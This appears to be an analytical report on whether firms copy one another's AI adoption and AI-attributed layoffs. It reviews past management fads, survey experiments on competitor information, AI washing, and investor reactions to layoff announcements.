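The table shows what the theories suggest will happen when firms copy AI purchases or job cuts. Some entries go slightly beyond the original texts, which cover how practices spread in more detail than how they end.

| Reason for copying | Who moves first | What latecomers do | How firms drop the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Firms with a practical use for AI | Announce AI programmes but measure little and leave daily work largely unchanged; announce cuts that they meet slowly | Slowly, and it may survive on paper |
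| Fashion | Firms close to consultants and the business press | Buy, cut or change their wording while promotion is at its height | Within a few years, when promoters move on |
| Informational cascade | The best-informed firms | Buy or cut even when their own trials went badly | Suddenly, after modest public evidence |
| Manager's reputation | Managers with secure positions | Match competitors' purchases and cuts despite private doubts | Reluctantly, then together once a respected rival does |

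The monthly count of AI-attributed cuts peaked in May 2026, had collapsed by October and jumped again in November. Copying for legitimacy should make practices stable, so fashion or a cascade fits these rapid swings better. The wording of announcements is the part most likely to have changed, since firms can revise it quickly. However, the swings may come from a few large announcements and involve no copying.

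Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that when people conform because others punish outsiders, or because a choice becomes more useful as more people make it, conformity grows stronger with each new follower. A cascade, by contrast, is as easy to break after a million followers as after three. If companies abandoned AI tools in large numbers after one disappointing study, that would be good evidence of a cascade. If they kept using them after several, legitimacy or real usefulness would be the more likely explanation.

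### Why imitation is hard to prove

Firms that do the same thing at the same time may have the same reason. If a much better AI model comes out in December and twenty software companies cut staff in the spring, all twenty may have tested the model and reached the same conclusion. High interest rates or a slump in technology shares could also lead them to cut costs at once.

This can look exactly like copying. Suppose every industry has two firms, and neither pays attention to the other. A good AI product appears in half of the industries, where each firm then adopts AI with 60% probability. In the other industries, the probability is 10%. Overall, 53% of firms whose rival has adopted AI will have adopted it too, compared with 25% of firms whose rival has not. A researcher who didn't know about the product would conclude that a rival's adoption doubles a firm's chance of adopting.

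The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993, after the way a person and their image in a mirror move together. He distinguished a firm's response to what its group does from its response to the group's characteristics and from the effect of circumstances that the whole group shares. In the standard model, a firm's AI spending depends on its industry's average spending, on how much paperwork the firm does, and on how much its industry does:

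*spending = a + b × industry's average spending + c × own paperwork + d × industry's average paperwork*

Here *b* measures imitation, and *d* covers such things as software companies designing better products for industries with a lot of paperwork. But average spending depends on average paperwork, so we can estimate *c* and the combination (*bc* + *d*)/(1 − *b*) from the data, but not *b* or *d* separately. If *c* is 1, strong imitation (*b* = 0.5, *d* = 0) and no imitation (*b* = 0, *d* = 1) both make the combination equal to 1, so no amount of data of this kind can tell them apart.

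A firm that copies others may be learning from them. A hospital that buys a system after another hospital publishes careful results is using that hospital's evidence. It should check whether its own patients and staff are similar, but it need not repeat the whole trial. Copying is harder to defend when a firm knows only that others bought the system, or when it ignores good evidence of its own.

Several research designs can separate these explanations:

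- **Randomly inform managers.** Researchers tell some managers, chosen at random, how many of their competitors use AI and then compare what the two groups do. A shared cause affects both groups equally, so it can't produce the difference. This is the cleanest design, but managers may answer a survey differently from how they spend money, so the study should follow their actual purchases.
- **Find a rival that adopted for an unrelated reason.** If a foreign parent company orders its American subsidiary to install an AI system, the order has nothing to do with conditions in the American market. Researchers can then see whether the subsidiary's American rivals follow. They may be reacting to a stronger competitor instead of copying it, and competition can push firms to automate without any imitation.
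- **Use networks that only partly overlap.** Company A shares a director with company B, which competes with company C. If A has no connection with C, then a change that affects only C should reach A only through B. This helps with the reflection problem, but companies that share directors are often alike in ways researchers can't see.
- **Compare reactions to choices and to results.** A firm that is learning should respond more strongly when a rival publishes good results than when it merely announces a purchase, and should hold back when the results are bad. A firm that copies for appearance or reputation should care mostly about how many others have adopted.
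- **Look for trials that firms ignored.** Internal records showing that a company's own test failed before it went ahead would point to a cascade or to worries about reputation. What its managers wrote at the time could show which. Such records usually become public only through lawsuits.

All of these designs work better for AI purchases than for job cuts. Researchers cannot randomly assign layoffs, and so few companies make large cuts that one unusual case can change the result.

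## What did earlier management and technology fads show?

Researchers have followed several earlier waves of adoption long enough to see how they ended. Firms that took up a fashionable technique often won admiration, higher pay for their chief executives or a higher share price, whether or not their results improved. Some of the techniques were still useful.

### Hospitals and total quality management

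Under total quality management (TQM), staff at every level keep measuring errors and delays, find their causes and remove them. For example, a hospital might time each step between a doctor's order for a blood test and the result, and discover that samples wait an hour for a porter. TQM spread from factories to American hospitals in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity*, combined a survey with archival records for more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters tailored total quality management (TQM) to their own needs to become more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by taking up its standard form. The researchers measured legitimacy partly by a national accreditation body's ratings.

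They also looked at each hospital's alliances and the hospital systems it belonged to. According to AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity*, a summary of the study, they expected early adopters to learn how to tailor TQM from partners that also used it, and late adopters with many such partners to conform more closely. The results supported this.

The hospitals that adopted early may have had better managers, who would have raised efficiency with or without a tailored programme. Hospitals also need accreditation, so a late adopter that installed the standard version may have been sensibly preparing for an inspection. Most companies that adopt AI face no such inspection.

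### Reputation and pay without better results

Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested whether ordinary companies also gain from following fashion. Their sample was the 100 largest American industrial companies with available data on reputation or executive pay. They counted press articles that mentioned each company together with quality programmes, self-managed teams or employee empowerment, and adjusted the counts for company size. To check what the companies had actually done, they used a list of firms with serious TQM programmes, which a former examiner for a national quality award had compiled by interviewing managers. The list included 36 of the 100 companies.

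Neither the articles nor the confirmed programmes predicted improvement in returns on sales, assets and equity over the following three to five years. Yet these companies rose in *Fortune*'s survey of the most admired companies, in which executives, directors and financial analysts rate firms in industries they know. Companies with a confirmed programme gained about 0.35 points more than others between 1991 and 1995, when the average score was 6.7. Their chief executives' salaries and bonuses also grew faster. These comparisons adjusted for company size, financial results, and earlier reputation or pay.

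Press coverage improved a company's reputation even after the researchers allowed for whether it had a confirmed programme. But coverage had no significant effect on ratings of financial soundness or use of assets, which outsiders can check against the accounts, or on long-term pay, which boards usually tie to performance. Financial analysts were as impressed as rival executives, and analysts are the main audience for what companies say about AI on earnings calls.

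TQM probably helped firms that took it seriously, though the public also gave credit to firms that did not. Easton and Jarrell (1998), who drew up the list of confirmed programmes, compared 108 of the firms on it with estimates of how they would have performed without TQM. Both accounting results and share returns improved, and the gains were larger at firms with more advanced programmes. Staw and Epstein had only 36 of these firms in their sample and judged each by the finances of the whole corporation. They acknowledged that a programme that halves defects in one factory may hardly change those figures.

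Success stories may have made Total Quality Management (TQM) look better than it was. Mark Zbaracki interviewed people at several organisations about TQM for a 1998 study, summarised on AcaWiki as *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*. He argued that managers heard about other firms' successes, built programmes on them, and then passed on mainly their own successes. Other managers can learn very little from such accounts about how often the programmes fail.

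### Information technology paid off later

Fashionable technology had a better record than fashionable management. Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, studied 109 large American companies and eight innovations that had each been in fashion, including e-commerce, software for managing customer relationships, and enterprise resource planning, which runs a company's finance, stock and orders in one system. Wang used articles that mentioned both a company and a technology to identify companies that the press associated with it, and survey data on planned spending to identify companies that paid for it.

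The table compares the results with those of Staw and Epstein.

| Group of companies | Reputation | Chief executive's salary and bonus | Financial performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More press mentions alongside quality, teams or empowerment (Staw and Epstein) | Rose | Rose | No improvement |
| Confirmed TQM programme (Staw and Epstein) | Rose | Rose | No improvement |
| More press mentions alongside a fashionable technology (Wang) | Rose | Rose | No difference |
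| More investment in fashionable technology (Wang) | Rose | Rose | Worse the next year, better by the third |

Press mentions improved a company's reputation even if it had not invested in the technology, but companies gained no reputation from technologies past their peak popularity. Most of the eight innovations became part of the adopters' everyday systems after the press lost interest. By contrast, Wang noted, many companies abandoned quality circles and TQM once these practices went out of fashion, and kept few benefits.

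The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Each $1 million of investment was associated with a gain of 0.66 points in reputation on a scale of 1 to 10. If that held for larger sums, spending $10 million would take a company with an average score past the top of the scale. The sample may also overstate the later gains, because it includes only large companies that *Fortune* ranked and that answered a survey. Companies badly damaged by a failed computer project would be less likely to appear in it.

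### Layoffs as a copied practice

In the 1980s many American employers envied Japan's lifetime employment, and consultants ran frequent seminars on it, according to the Chicago Fed's *Public policy and downsizing decisions*. Within a few years, mass layoffs had become fashionable. Fligstein and Shin's *Shareholder Value and the Transformation of the American Economy* lists layoffs among the tactics that large US companies used to raise their share prices, along with mergers and selling off unrelated businesses.

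The effect of layoffs on profits was uncertain, which may have helped them spread. In *Organizational downsizing*, McKinley, Sanchez and Schick asked why companies were so eager to cut jobs despite that uncertainty, and attributed much of the eagerness to social forces, including one they called "cloning". *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* gives layoffs and quality circles as examples of practices that tend to spread by bandwagon because their gains are hard to quantify.

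The most detailed evidence on how layoffs spread comes from Japan, where large companies had for decades promised regular employees a job until retirement. In *Safety in Numbers*, Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001) used data on 1,638 listed companies in 18 industries to study how firms abandoned that promise between 1990 and 1997. They counted a company as downsizing in any year its workforce fell by at least 5%, so they measured actual reductions instead of announcements.

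Fewer than 100 of these companies downsized in 1990, but nearly 400 did in 1997. Companies with poor profits and falling sales were the most likely to cut. At first, large, old and prestigious companies and those that paid high wages held back even when they were losing money. They became much less reluctant as the share of companies that had recently downsized grew. Ahmadjian and Robinson call this "safety in numbers", because newspapers were less likely to single out a company when many others were doing the same. In 1993 the electronics company Pioneer gave 35 senior employees a choice between retirement and dismissal. The press treated it as a sign that jobs for life were ending, and Pioneer withdrew the plan within weeks. A few years later, similar announcements attracted little notice.

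As more companies downsized in 1990s Japan, much else also increased, including general doubts about lifetime employment. The researchers controlled for economic growth and a steady time trend, but with only eight years of data they could not rule out every shared cause. The evidence for safety in numbers was also weaker for cuts of 10% or more.

Japanese companies seem to have followed one another more in when they downsized than in why, since those that downsized throughout the period were still mostly those with poor results. Ahmadjian and Robinson contrast this with research on American layoffs from 1979 to 1994 by the sociologist Art Budros, who found that firms increasingly seemed to cut jobs to please shareholders, whether or not they needed to. Large American firms were more likely to cut jobs than small ones, the opposite of the early pattern in Japan.

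Like the Japanese companies, one with falling sales today might wait until several competitors have blamed AI for layoffs before announcing its own.

The Japanese figures also overstate the loss of job security. Ahmadjian and Robinson counted 5% workforce reductions even when companies made them by freezing hiring, moving people to affiliated firms or encouraging early retirement. Kambayashi and Kato (2017), in *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years*, found that established Japanese employees in their thirties and early forties were still much more likely to keep their jobs than similar Americans. Younger people and recent recruits lost more job security.

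### How firms performed after layoffs

By the end of the 1990s, most research on layoffs dealt with their effects, which "usually are negative", according to Budros (1999) in *A Conceptual Framework for Analyzing Why Organizations Downsize*. But comparing a company's results before and after layoffs can mislead in either direction. Companies often cut jobs because they are already in trouble, and that trouble may explain the poor results afterwards. A company that cuts jobs at its lowest point may recover for reasons unrelated to the cuts.

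Comparing companies within the same industry reduces these problems. Cascio, Young and Morris (1997) examined 537 companies in the S&P 500 between 1980 and 1994. Those that cut staff but kept most of their plant and equipment did no better than the average company in their industry, while those that cut both earned higher returns than their industry. Closing a loss-making factory ends unprofitable work, but a company that only dismisses people has fewer of them to do the same work, unless something else has changed.

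Guthrie and Datta (2008) found that layoffs lowered later profitability, most in fast-growing and research-intensive industries. Software companies, which announced many of the AI-attributed cuts, are usually in both groups. This is good reason to doubt that cutting staff raises profits by itself, but the evidence predates generative AI. If software can now do the work of the people who leave, layoffs could turn out better than in the 1990s.

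### What investors paid for a new name

A company can also follow a fashion by changing only its name. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-related names, many ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Their shares earned an abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement.

Companies that adopted dot-com names saw similar gains whether or not they did much business on the internet. The researchers found no sign that the gains reversed in the following months, but their data came from a boom that ended in March 2000. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002. Rau, Cooper and colleagues later found that companies that dropped their dot-com names after the crash also gained, with abnormal returns of about 64% over 60 days.

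Investors reacted similarly to blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin. In December 2017 the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its share price nearly tripled that day. The blockchain business never began operating, and the SEC cancelled the registration of the company's shares in 2021.

Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2020) found that companies that adopted blockchain-related names gained a share price premium that lasted for months. Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019) studied companies that first mentioned blockchain in official notices to investors. When the plans were vague, the shares rose at first but lost the gain within about 30 days. These findings do not really conflict, because the studies cover different events. Neither study gives a reason to treat a share price jump as evidence that a company uses the technology well.

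Investors were right that the internet would transform business, but they still paid for company names that did not show whether or how a company used it. A rise in a company's share price after it mentions AI is equally weak evidence either way.

### How long real gains can take

Some technologies looked disappointing for years before they raised productivity. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories began buying electric motors in the late nineteenth century but saw large gains only in the 1920s. Early buyers often used one big motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The gains came when firms put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

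Computers followed a similar course. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) used data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost, which left almost no productivity gain. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to investments that accompanied the computers but took longer, such as redesigned processes and new skills.

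Supporters of AI can fairly cite these cases. If generative AI follows the technologies in Wang's study, companies that invested seriously in 2023 or 2024 should have better results by 2026 or 2027. On the timescale that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found, the largest gains would come around 2030. AI could produce gains sooner, because it runs on computers that firms already own and people can instruct it in ordinary language. It could also take longer, because firms may have to redesign work each time a much better model appears.

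A company that cuts staff and credits AI is combining two practices with different records. Large firms that invested in new technology usually gained eventually, while earlier research on layoffs is mostly discouraging. If firms needed several years to turn computers into higher output, a company that bought an AI system in January is unlikely to have replaced a tenth of its staff by March, unless the system does one well-defined job.

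### Signs for judging the AI evidence

Admiration, executive pay and share prices rose for useful techniques and empty ones alike, so they can't tell the two apart. Five other signs did better:

- Performance improves with use, not with publicity. In Wang's study only spending on the technology predicted better results later, and press mentions predicted none. For AI, researchers should compare companies by how much their staff use it, and ignore how often executives mention it.
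- Companies adapt the practice to their own work. The hospitals that did so became more efficient. A company that has done the same with AI should be able to say which tasks it tried to hand over and then took back, and why.
- The companies that act are the ones with a reason to. In Japan, poor results continued to predict cuts even after cutting became common. If AI is replacing workers, cuts should be deepest where AI does most of the work. If they are deepest where sales are falling, or where a rival has just announced layoffs, AI is probably an excuse or a fashion.
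- Measurements close to the work improve first, and company results follow. TQM should reduce defects before it raises profits, and an AI system should settle claims faster, with no more errors, before it lowers a company's costs. If gains on single tasks still haven't reached company accounts after five to seven years, slow adoption is no longer a good explanation.
- Companies keep the practice when the press moves on. They kept their customer databases and gave up their quality circles. AI tools that staff still use heavily in a company that has stopped talking about them are probably worth the money.

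If a company discloses enough, outsiders can look for signs of adaptation and a reason to act as soon as it announces job cuts. The other signs take years to appear.

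## Do firms adopt AI because other firms do?

To some extent they do, at least in their plans. In late 2025, economists told half of 3,316 European firms how many of their competitors had invested in AI. Those firms planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI over the following year, compared with 8.3% for the other half. The economists chose which firms to tell at random, so a shared cause such as a better AI model can't explain the difference.

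### How the European experiment worked

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran the experiment in *Innovation without borders* as part of a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Senior executives, such as finance directors, in twelve euro area countries answer the survey, mostly by telephone. More than half of the firms had fewer than 15 employees.

Each executive first guessed what percentage of "other firms like yours, in the same sector and of a similar size" had invested in AI by June 2025. They guessed once for their own country and once for Germany, France and Italy together. The interviewers then read the real percentages, calculated from an earlier round of the survey, to half of the firms. Finally, all the executives forecast how many competitors would invest in the next 12 months and how much of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

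Executives guessed that about 16% of their domestic competitors had invested in AI, on average 14 points too low. Learning the real figure raised the share of competitors they expected to invest in the coming year from 23.6% to 27.9%. From these shifts, the researchers estimated that for each extra point in that expected share, a firm plans to devote another 0.57 percentage points of its investment to AI. Expectations about firms in Germany, France and Italy had no significant effect.

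The interviewers told firms how many competitors used AI, but not whether it had helped those competitors. The firms were therefore responding to other firms' choices rather than their results, which is close to mimetic adoption. A firm could still sensibly respond because it fears losing customers to rivals that use AI, or because it infers that a tool many similar firms bought is probably worth buying, as in an informational cascade.

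Baumann and colleagues found some support for the first reason. Smaller firms responded about twice as strongly as larger ones, as did firms in markets with many competitors compared with those in concentrated markets. But the information changed beliefs only weakly among the smaller firms and in the more competitive markets, so those estimates are unreliable.

The main weakness is that the experiment measured plans. An executive who has just heard that competitors are ahead may name a higher figure to avoid sounding backward, without committing the firm to it. The interviewers also described the other firms as "potential competitors", which may have encouraged executives to think of AI as a race.

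### Two more experiments

The table compares this experiment with two others that also gave firms information at random.

| | Germany | Italy | Twelve euro area countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Menkhoff | Cullen and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
| Date | June 2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Information | AI productivity studies, or AI adoption in the firm's industry | Share of similar firms using AI or robots | Share of similar firms that had invested in AI |
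| Outcome | Actual AI adoption a year later | Plans to use AI or robots by 2027 | Share of investment planned for AI |
| Result | Higher where the respondent had high decision authority | Higher for robots, no clear change for AI | Higher by 1.8 points |

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment on about 3,080 Italian firms with at least 20 employees. Learning how many competitors used AI and robots raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 percentage points and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2, but neither change was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on AI plans, since the true effect for generative AI could plausibly be an increase of as much as 5 points.

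This null result can be reconciled with the European result because the surveys asked different questions. The Italian survey asked whether a firm would use AI at all, and about half of the firms that received no information already planned to. The European survey asked how much firms would spend on AI. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned any AI investment, they found no significant effect. So there is decent evidence that news about competitors changes the size of a firm's AI budget, but little evidence that it leads firms without AI plans to adopt AI.

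The Italian firms also received a single figure for AI and robots combined, which a machine-tool maker could reasonably have assumed was mostly about robots.

The researchers suggested that AI was too new, and its use too experimental, for competitors' choices to influence firms much. *Competing in the Dark*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's account of the Italian study, predicts that once AI matures, firms will respond to competitors' AI as they do to competitors' robots. The European result, from a few months later, fits that prediction, although the difference in questions could explain it just as well.

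The German experiment is the only one of the three to follow what firms did. According to the trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2024), one group of firms read about studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and another learned the adoption rate in its own industry. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2025) reports that the information made executives think AI more productive. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. News about competitors also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, a sign that they took the competition seriously.

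The restriction to people with authority makes sense, since a junior accountant who learns something about AI can't buy it for the company. But the result holds only for part of the sample, and subgroup results are more likely to be flukes than results for the whole sample.

### Competitors' pressure and what firms say about AI

Firms under pressure from competitors may also exaggerate their AI investments. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, tested this by ranking listed American companies against their peers in two ways. One ranking used how much a company discussed AI investments it had already made in its annual reports or earnings calls. The other used the share of its employees with AI skills, taken from LinkedIn profiles. A company that ranks much higher on the first measure than on the second is AI washing, in the sense of overstating its investment in AI.

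Ju measured pressure by dividing competitors' accumulated research spending by the company's own, giving more weight to competitors with similar products. Companies under more pressure hired more people with AI skills and talked more about AI, but the talk increased more. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure widened the gap between a company's rankings for AI talk and AI hiring by about 0.8 on a ten-step scale.

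The measure of pressure is flawed because a company with less research of its own scores higher, even if its competitors do nothing differently. A company with $10 million of accumulated research facing competitors with $50 million scores 5, but it would score 10 if its own research were worth only $5 million. Companies that spend little on research may also be the kind that talk about AI without hiring for it.

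Ju addresses this by using research tax credits in other states, which lead competitors there to spend more on research but don't directly affect the company's own research costs. The result held. Another version of *Caught up in the AI rat race* also uses sudden AI breakthroughs as a source of pressure. But a competitor that spends more on research may not be spending the extra money on AI, so the study is good evidence that competition inflates AI talk and weaker evidence that companies copy one another's AI projects.

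Counting AI specialists also works better for the years before 2023 than for 2026. A law firm can now buy an AI system for all its staff without employing anyone who could build one, and Ju's method would count an accurate description of that purchase as exaggeration.

### Similar firms may just be in similar situations

Without an experiment, it is hard to tell whether firms are copying each other or responding to a common cause. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues used the adoption rates of similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI. They took the similarity as a sign that the same technology suits the same kinds of firm on both continents, but it could also mean that European firms were following American ones. Baumann and colleagues' finding that European firms hardly respond to foreign competitors favours the first explanation,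 although they did not ask about American competitors. The same doubt applies to research that treats AI as spreading from firm to firm like a disease, such as *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies* by Dahlke, Beck and colleagues.

AI can also spread between firms without imitation. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) stresses that people who change jobs take their practical knowledge of AI with them. A bank that hires engineers from a competitor may soon run similar systems because they know how to build them. Directors who sit on several boards may have a similar effect. Cullen and colleagues cite evidence that information spreads through board members' informal networks, although companies that share directors are often alike anyway.

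Much of the variation in adoption has explanations inside the firm:

- *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examined when listed companies first bought OpenAI's product for large organisations. Those that had invested more per employee in research, software and administration were more likely to buy it. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, only the link with research remained clear.
- In the survey that Baumann and colleagues used, 38% of all firms reported moderate or significant use of AI, and the figure reached 56% among young firms. A new firm has fewer old systems and habits to replace. Yotzov and colleagues also found that AI use was highest among larger and more productive firms.
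- *AI Adoption in S&amp;P 500 Firms* found that adoption had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with technology companies moving fast and others slowly. If large companies had mainly been following the crowd, adoption should have spread more evenly across industries.

These patterns are consistent with firms buying AI because it suits them. They don't rule out imitation, since young technology firms also watch one another closely, and a productive firm can afford a tool it doesn't need.

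### Who is enthusiastic inside the firm

The people who decide to adopt AI see it very differently from most of those who have to use it. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) analyzes about 12.1 million anonymous reviews that American employees have posted since 2008 on Glassdoor, an employer-rating website. "Positional" refers to rank within a company, so the paper does not test whether companies copy one another.

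Keum and Wang counted how often reviewers used any of 34 AI-related terms and noted whether the terms appeared in the section for an employer's good points or the one for its bad points. Language models then rated the tone of each sentence about AI and sorted it by topic. A data company estimated each reviewer's seniority, largely from job titles, on a seven-level scale from entry-level to senior executive. The strictest comparison was limited to reviewers in the same company, year and occupation.

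Even there, senior employees mentioned AI more often. They also wrote about it more favourably and linked it to strategy and innovation, while junior employees linked it to their careers and relationships with colleagues. Rank predicted mentions of AI at least as well as the standard measures of how much of an occupation's work AI can do.

Companies whose executives had mentioned AI more often over the previous three years received lower ratings for leadership and culture from staff below executive level. Those staff may have disliked a badly planned AI programme or feared for their jobs, or the companies may have been in trouble for other reasons.

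The study is correlational, and reviewers choose whether to post. Mentions of AI increased about ninefold from 2021 but still appeared in fewer than 1% of reviews in 2026. Senior employees were also more positive than junior ones about outsourcing and older kinds of automation, so part of the pattern probably reflects how managers regard anything that saves labour.

Keum and Wang cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, while 31% of employees said they were. This gap helps explain how firms could come to imitate each other. Executives who misjudge their employees' enthusiasm by that much may be getting little honest information from them, and would then give more weight to a competitor's announcement.

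The reviews also provide some evidence that companies do more than talk about AI. Employees mentioned AI more when their company advertised more AI jobs and when its annual report discussed AI more. This evidence is modest, since employees may mention AI simply because their managers often talk about it.

### What executives give as their reasons

Executives rarely name imitation as a motive. In the European survey, firms that used AI chose their two main reasons from a list. The reasons were improving core processes (28%), improving other processes (25%), research and innovation (14%), reducing personnel costs (12%) and widening the range of products (9%). None of these is pressure from competitors, a board or investors, so the answers are weak evidence about such pressure, which few executives would want to admit to an interviewer. They are better evidence that saving on staff was a fairly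 uncommon reason for using AI.

Bughin and Seong, whom Ju cites, did conclude in 2018 that pressure from competitors was the largest influence on firms' decisions to adopt AI. AI then usually meant a custom-built system for a task such as predicting demand, a much bigger commitment than a chatbot subscription.

The European figures suggest that many firms plan to spend money on AI before they have much use for it. Among firms that received no information about competitors, 78% planned to spend something on AI in the next year, but only 38% of all the firms surveyed used it more than very occasionally. So roughly 40% or more planned to pay for AI they hardly used. Among firms with little or no AI use, one of the two most common obstacles was that they did not see it as useful.

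Firms that adopt AI could be imitating other firms, but they could also be experimenting sensibly. Most firms planned to put less than 10% of their investment into AI, and a firm can't find out what a tool does for it without trying it.

### Targets for using AI

Some employers require their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo that made using AI well a basic expectation of every employee and added questions about it to performance reviews. He argued that AI is a skill people learn by using it a lot. This is a reasonable argument for tracking use, because staff who never open a tool can't discover what it is good for. An employer may also want to know whether anyone uses the licences it pays for.

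A measure of AI use can become misleading when firms treat it as a goal. If a company ranks its engineers by how much text their AI tools process, an engineer can climb the ranking by having an agent summarise files that nobody will read. The company will then record rising adoption while the work stays the same. The developers whom He and colleagues studied could have inflated their count of code changes in a similar way. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) uses the term "symbolic implementation" for superficial AI features that add no real value. Elsayed applies the term to companies' products, but a usage ranking can produce similarly superficial AI use inside a firm.

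Inflated use would also distort other evidence, such as Ramp's index of AI spending per employee, which includes spending by engineers who finish projects and by those padding a score, without separating them. A company could check for inflated use by removing the target for a month and seeing how much use remains.

### How much imitation this amounts to

The European estimate cannot be used to calculate how much of all AI spending is imitation. Firms that received no information expected 23.6% of their domestic competitors to invest. If each of those percentage points raised a firm's own planned AI share by 0.57 points, a firm that expected no competitors to invest would plan a share 13.4 points lower. The average planned share was 8.3%, so the result would be below zero. The response must be weaker when firms expect few competitors to invest, and the experiment did not measure how much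 weaker.

The direct effect of the information is the more reliable figure. The information raised planned AI spending by about a fifth, or 1.8 percentage points of investment. For a firm that invests €1 million a year, this imitation amounts to €18,000, which most firms could easily reverse.

Firms also underestimated how many of their competitors had invested in AI, so they were not adopting it in the belief that everyone else already had. This is evidence against a general AI fashion among small European firms. Large American companies may be more prone to imitation, since their executives hear about competitors' AI on earnings calls, but none of the three experiments included them.

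The evidence that firms imitate each other is reasonably good for how much they budget for AI and what they say about it, but poor for whether they start using it. There is no comparable evidence for layoffs, because none of the experiments asked executives whether they would cut jobs if they learned that their competitors had.

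## Do investors reward layoffs that cite AI?

So far, investors have not rewarded these layoffs on average. When US companies announced layoffs and attributed them to AI, the average share-price reaction was close to zero, according to Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts found that shares fell by about 2% after layoffs that companies attributed to favourable reasons such as automation. Shares in a few companies, such as Block, did jump.

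Managers may still cite AI to please investors, since the shares might have fallen further with any other explanation.

### Why a manager might blame AI

Signalling means taking a visible action to persuade outsiders of a quality they cannot observe. Layoffs could serve as a signal because investors can't see how well a company's AI works. A company's accounts show its revenue and headcount, but not whether its software settles insurance claims correctly. Companies' own explanations are often very vague, according to the newspaper Arab Times (2026), which found it hard to tell the real reason for a cut from the message a business wants to give Wall Street.

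The argument also depends on investors preferring layoffs caused by AI to layoffs caused by weak sales. A company that lays people off because orders are falling reveals that it expects to sell less, while one that replaces them with software can sell as much as before at a lower cost. According to *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025), investors have long made a similar distinction, buying shares when a company presented layoffs as a strategic restructuring and selling when it blamed falling sales and rising costs. The preference for AI layoffs is the argument's weakest premise, because it holds only if investors believe the AI explanation.

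Finally, managers must care about the share price and be free to choose which reason they give for layoffs. Most chief executives of listed companies own shares in them, and most large layoffs have several causes. A manager can therefore cite AI and omit the other causes without lying.

If all this holds, a manager who is cutting staff anyway will tend to mention AI. It doesn't follow that managers make cuts for the sake of the announcement, which would make sense only if the share price rose enough to make up for losing people the company still needs.

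### A signal that any firm can send

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal is informative only if it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. Employers can use a difficult degree to identify able workers because less able students find it harder to finish. Naming AI in a press release is about equally easy for every company, so investors can't use it alone to identify the companies that have automated the work.

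Layoffs do more harm to a company that needs the staff, so a company that makes them can probably spare the people it dismisses. But it may be able to spare them because its orders are falling or because its software is excellent, and investors can't tell which from a 10% cut alone. Only the company's stated reason distinguishes the two, and a company can easily give that reason whether or not it is true.

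Suppose a company's shares are worth $110 if AI does the work of the employees the company laid off, and $90 if the company laid them off because sales are weak. Investors can't tell which is true, so the share price after a layoff attributed to AI depends on what proportion of such claims they think are genuine.

| Claims investors think are genuine | Share price after citing AI | Gain over admitting weak sales |
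|---|---|---|
| 100% | $110 | $20 |
| 75% | $105 | $15 |
| 50% | $100 | $10 |
| 25% | $95 | $5 |

The first companies with weak sales to cite AI gain $20 a share. As others follow, investors learn to expect the excuse, and most of the gain disappears. A company with weak sales still does better by citing AI than by admitting the real reason, so the practice doesn't stop by itself. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which good and bad companies send the same signal and investors can't learn anything from it.

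Companies whose AI works lose when investors can't tell their claims from false ones. For example, a company worth $110 sells for $100 if investors think half the claims are false. It therefore has a reason to publish evidence that a weaker company can't copy, such as audited figures for the work its software does. Few companies have done so, which slightly favours the sceptics, although competition and the fear of lawsuits are also reasons to keep such figures private.

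A fall in the share price is also compatible with the signalling argument. Suppose that before the layoffs investors saw a 60% chance that the company was the $110 kind, which put its shares at $102. Companies with weak sales cut staff more often, so after the layoffs investors lower their estimate to 50%, and the shares fall 2% to $100. If the company had admitted weak sales, the shares would have fallen almost 12% to $90. The manager would therefore still have done better by citing AI.

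### Goldman's 2% fall

Goldman Sachs analysts matched recent layoff announcements with listed companies' earnings reports and share prices. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave what the analysts called benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Clifford reports that these companies' shares fell by an average of 2%, and that shares in the companies citing restructuring fell further.

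The analysts concluded that investors did not believe the companies' explanations. Capital spending, debt and interest costs grew faster at the companies announcing layoffs than at others in the same industry, and profits grew more slowly. The companies' real motive might therefore have been to cut costs.

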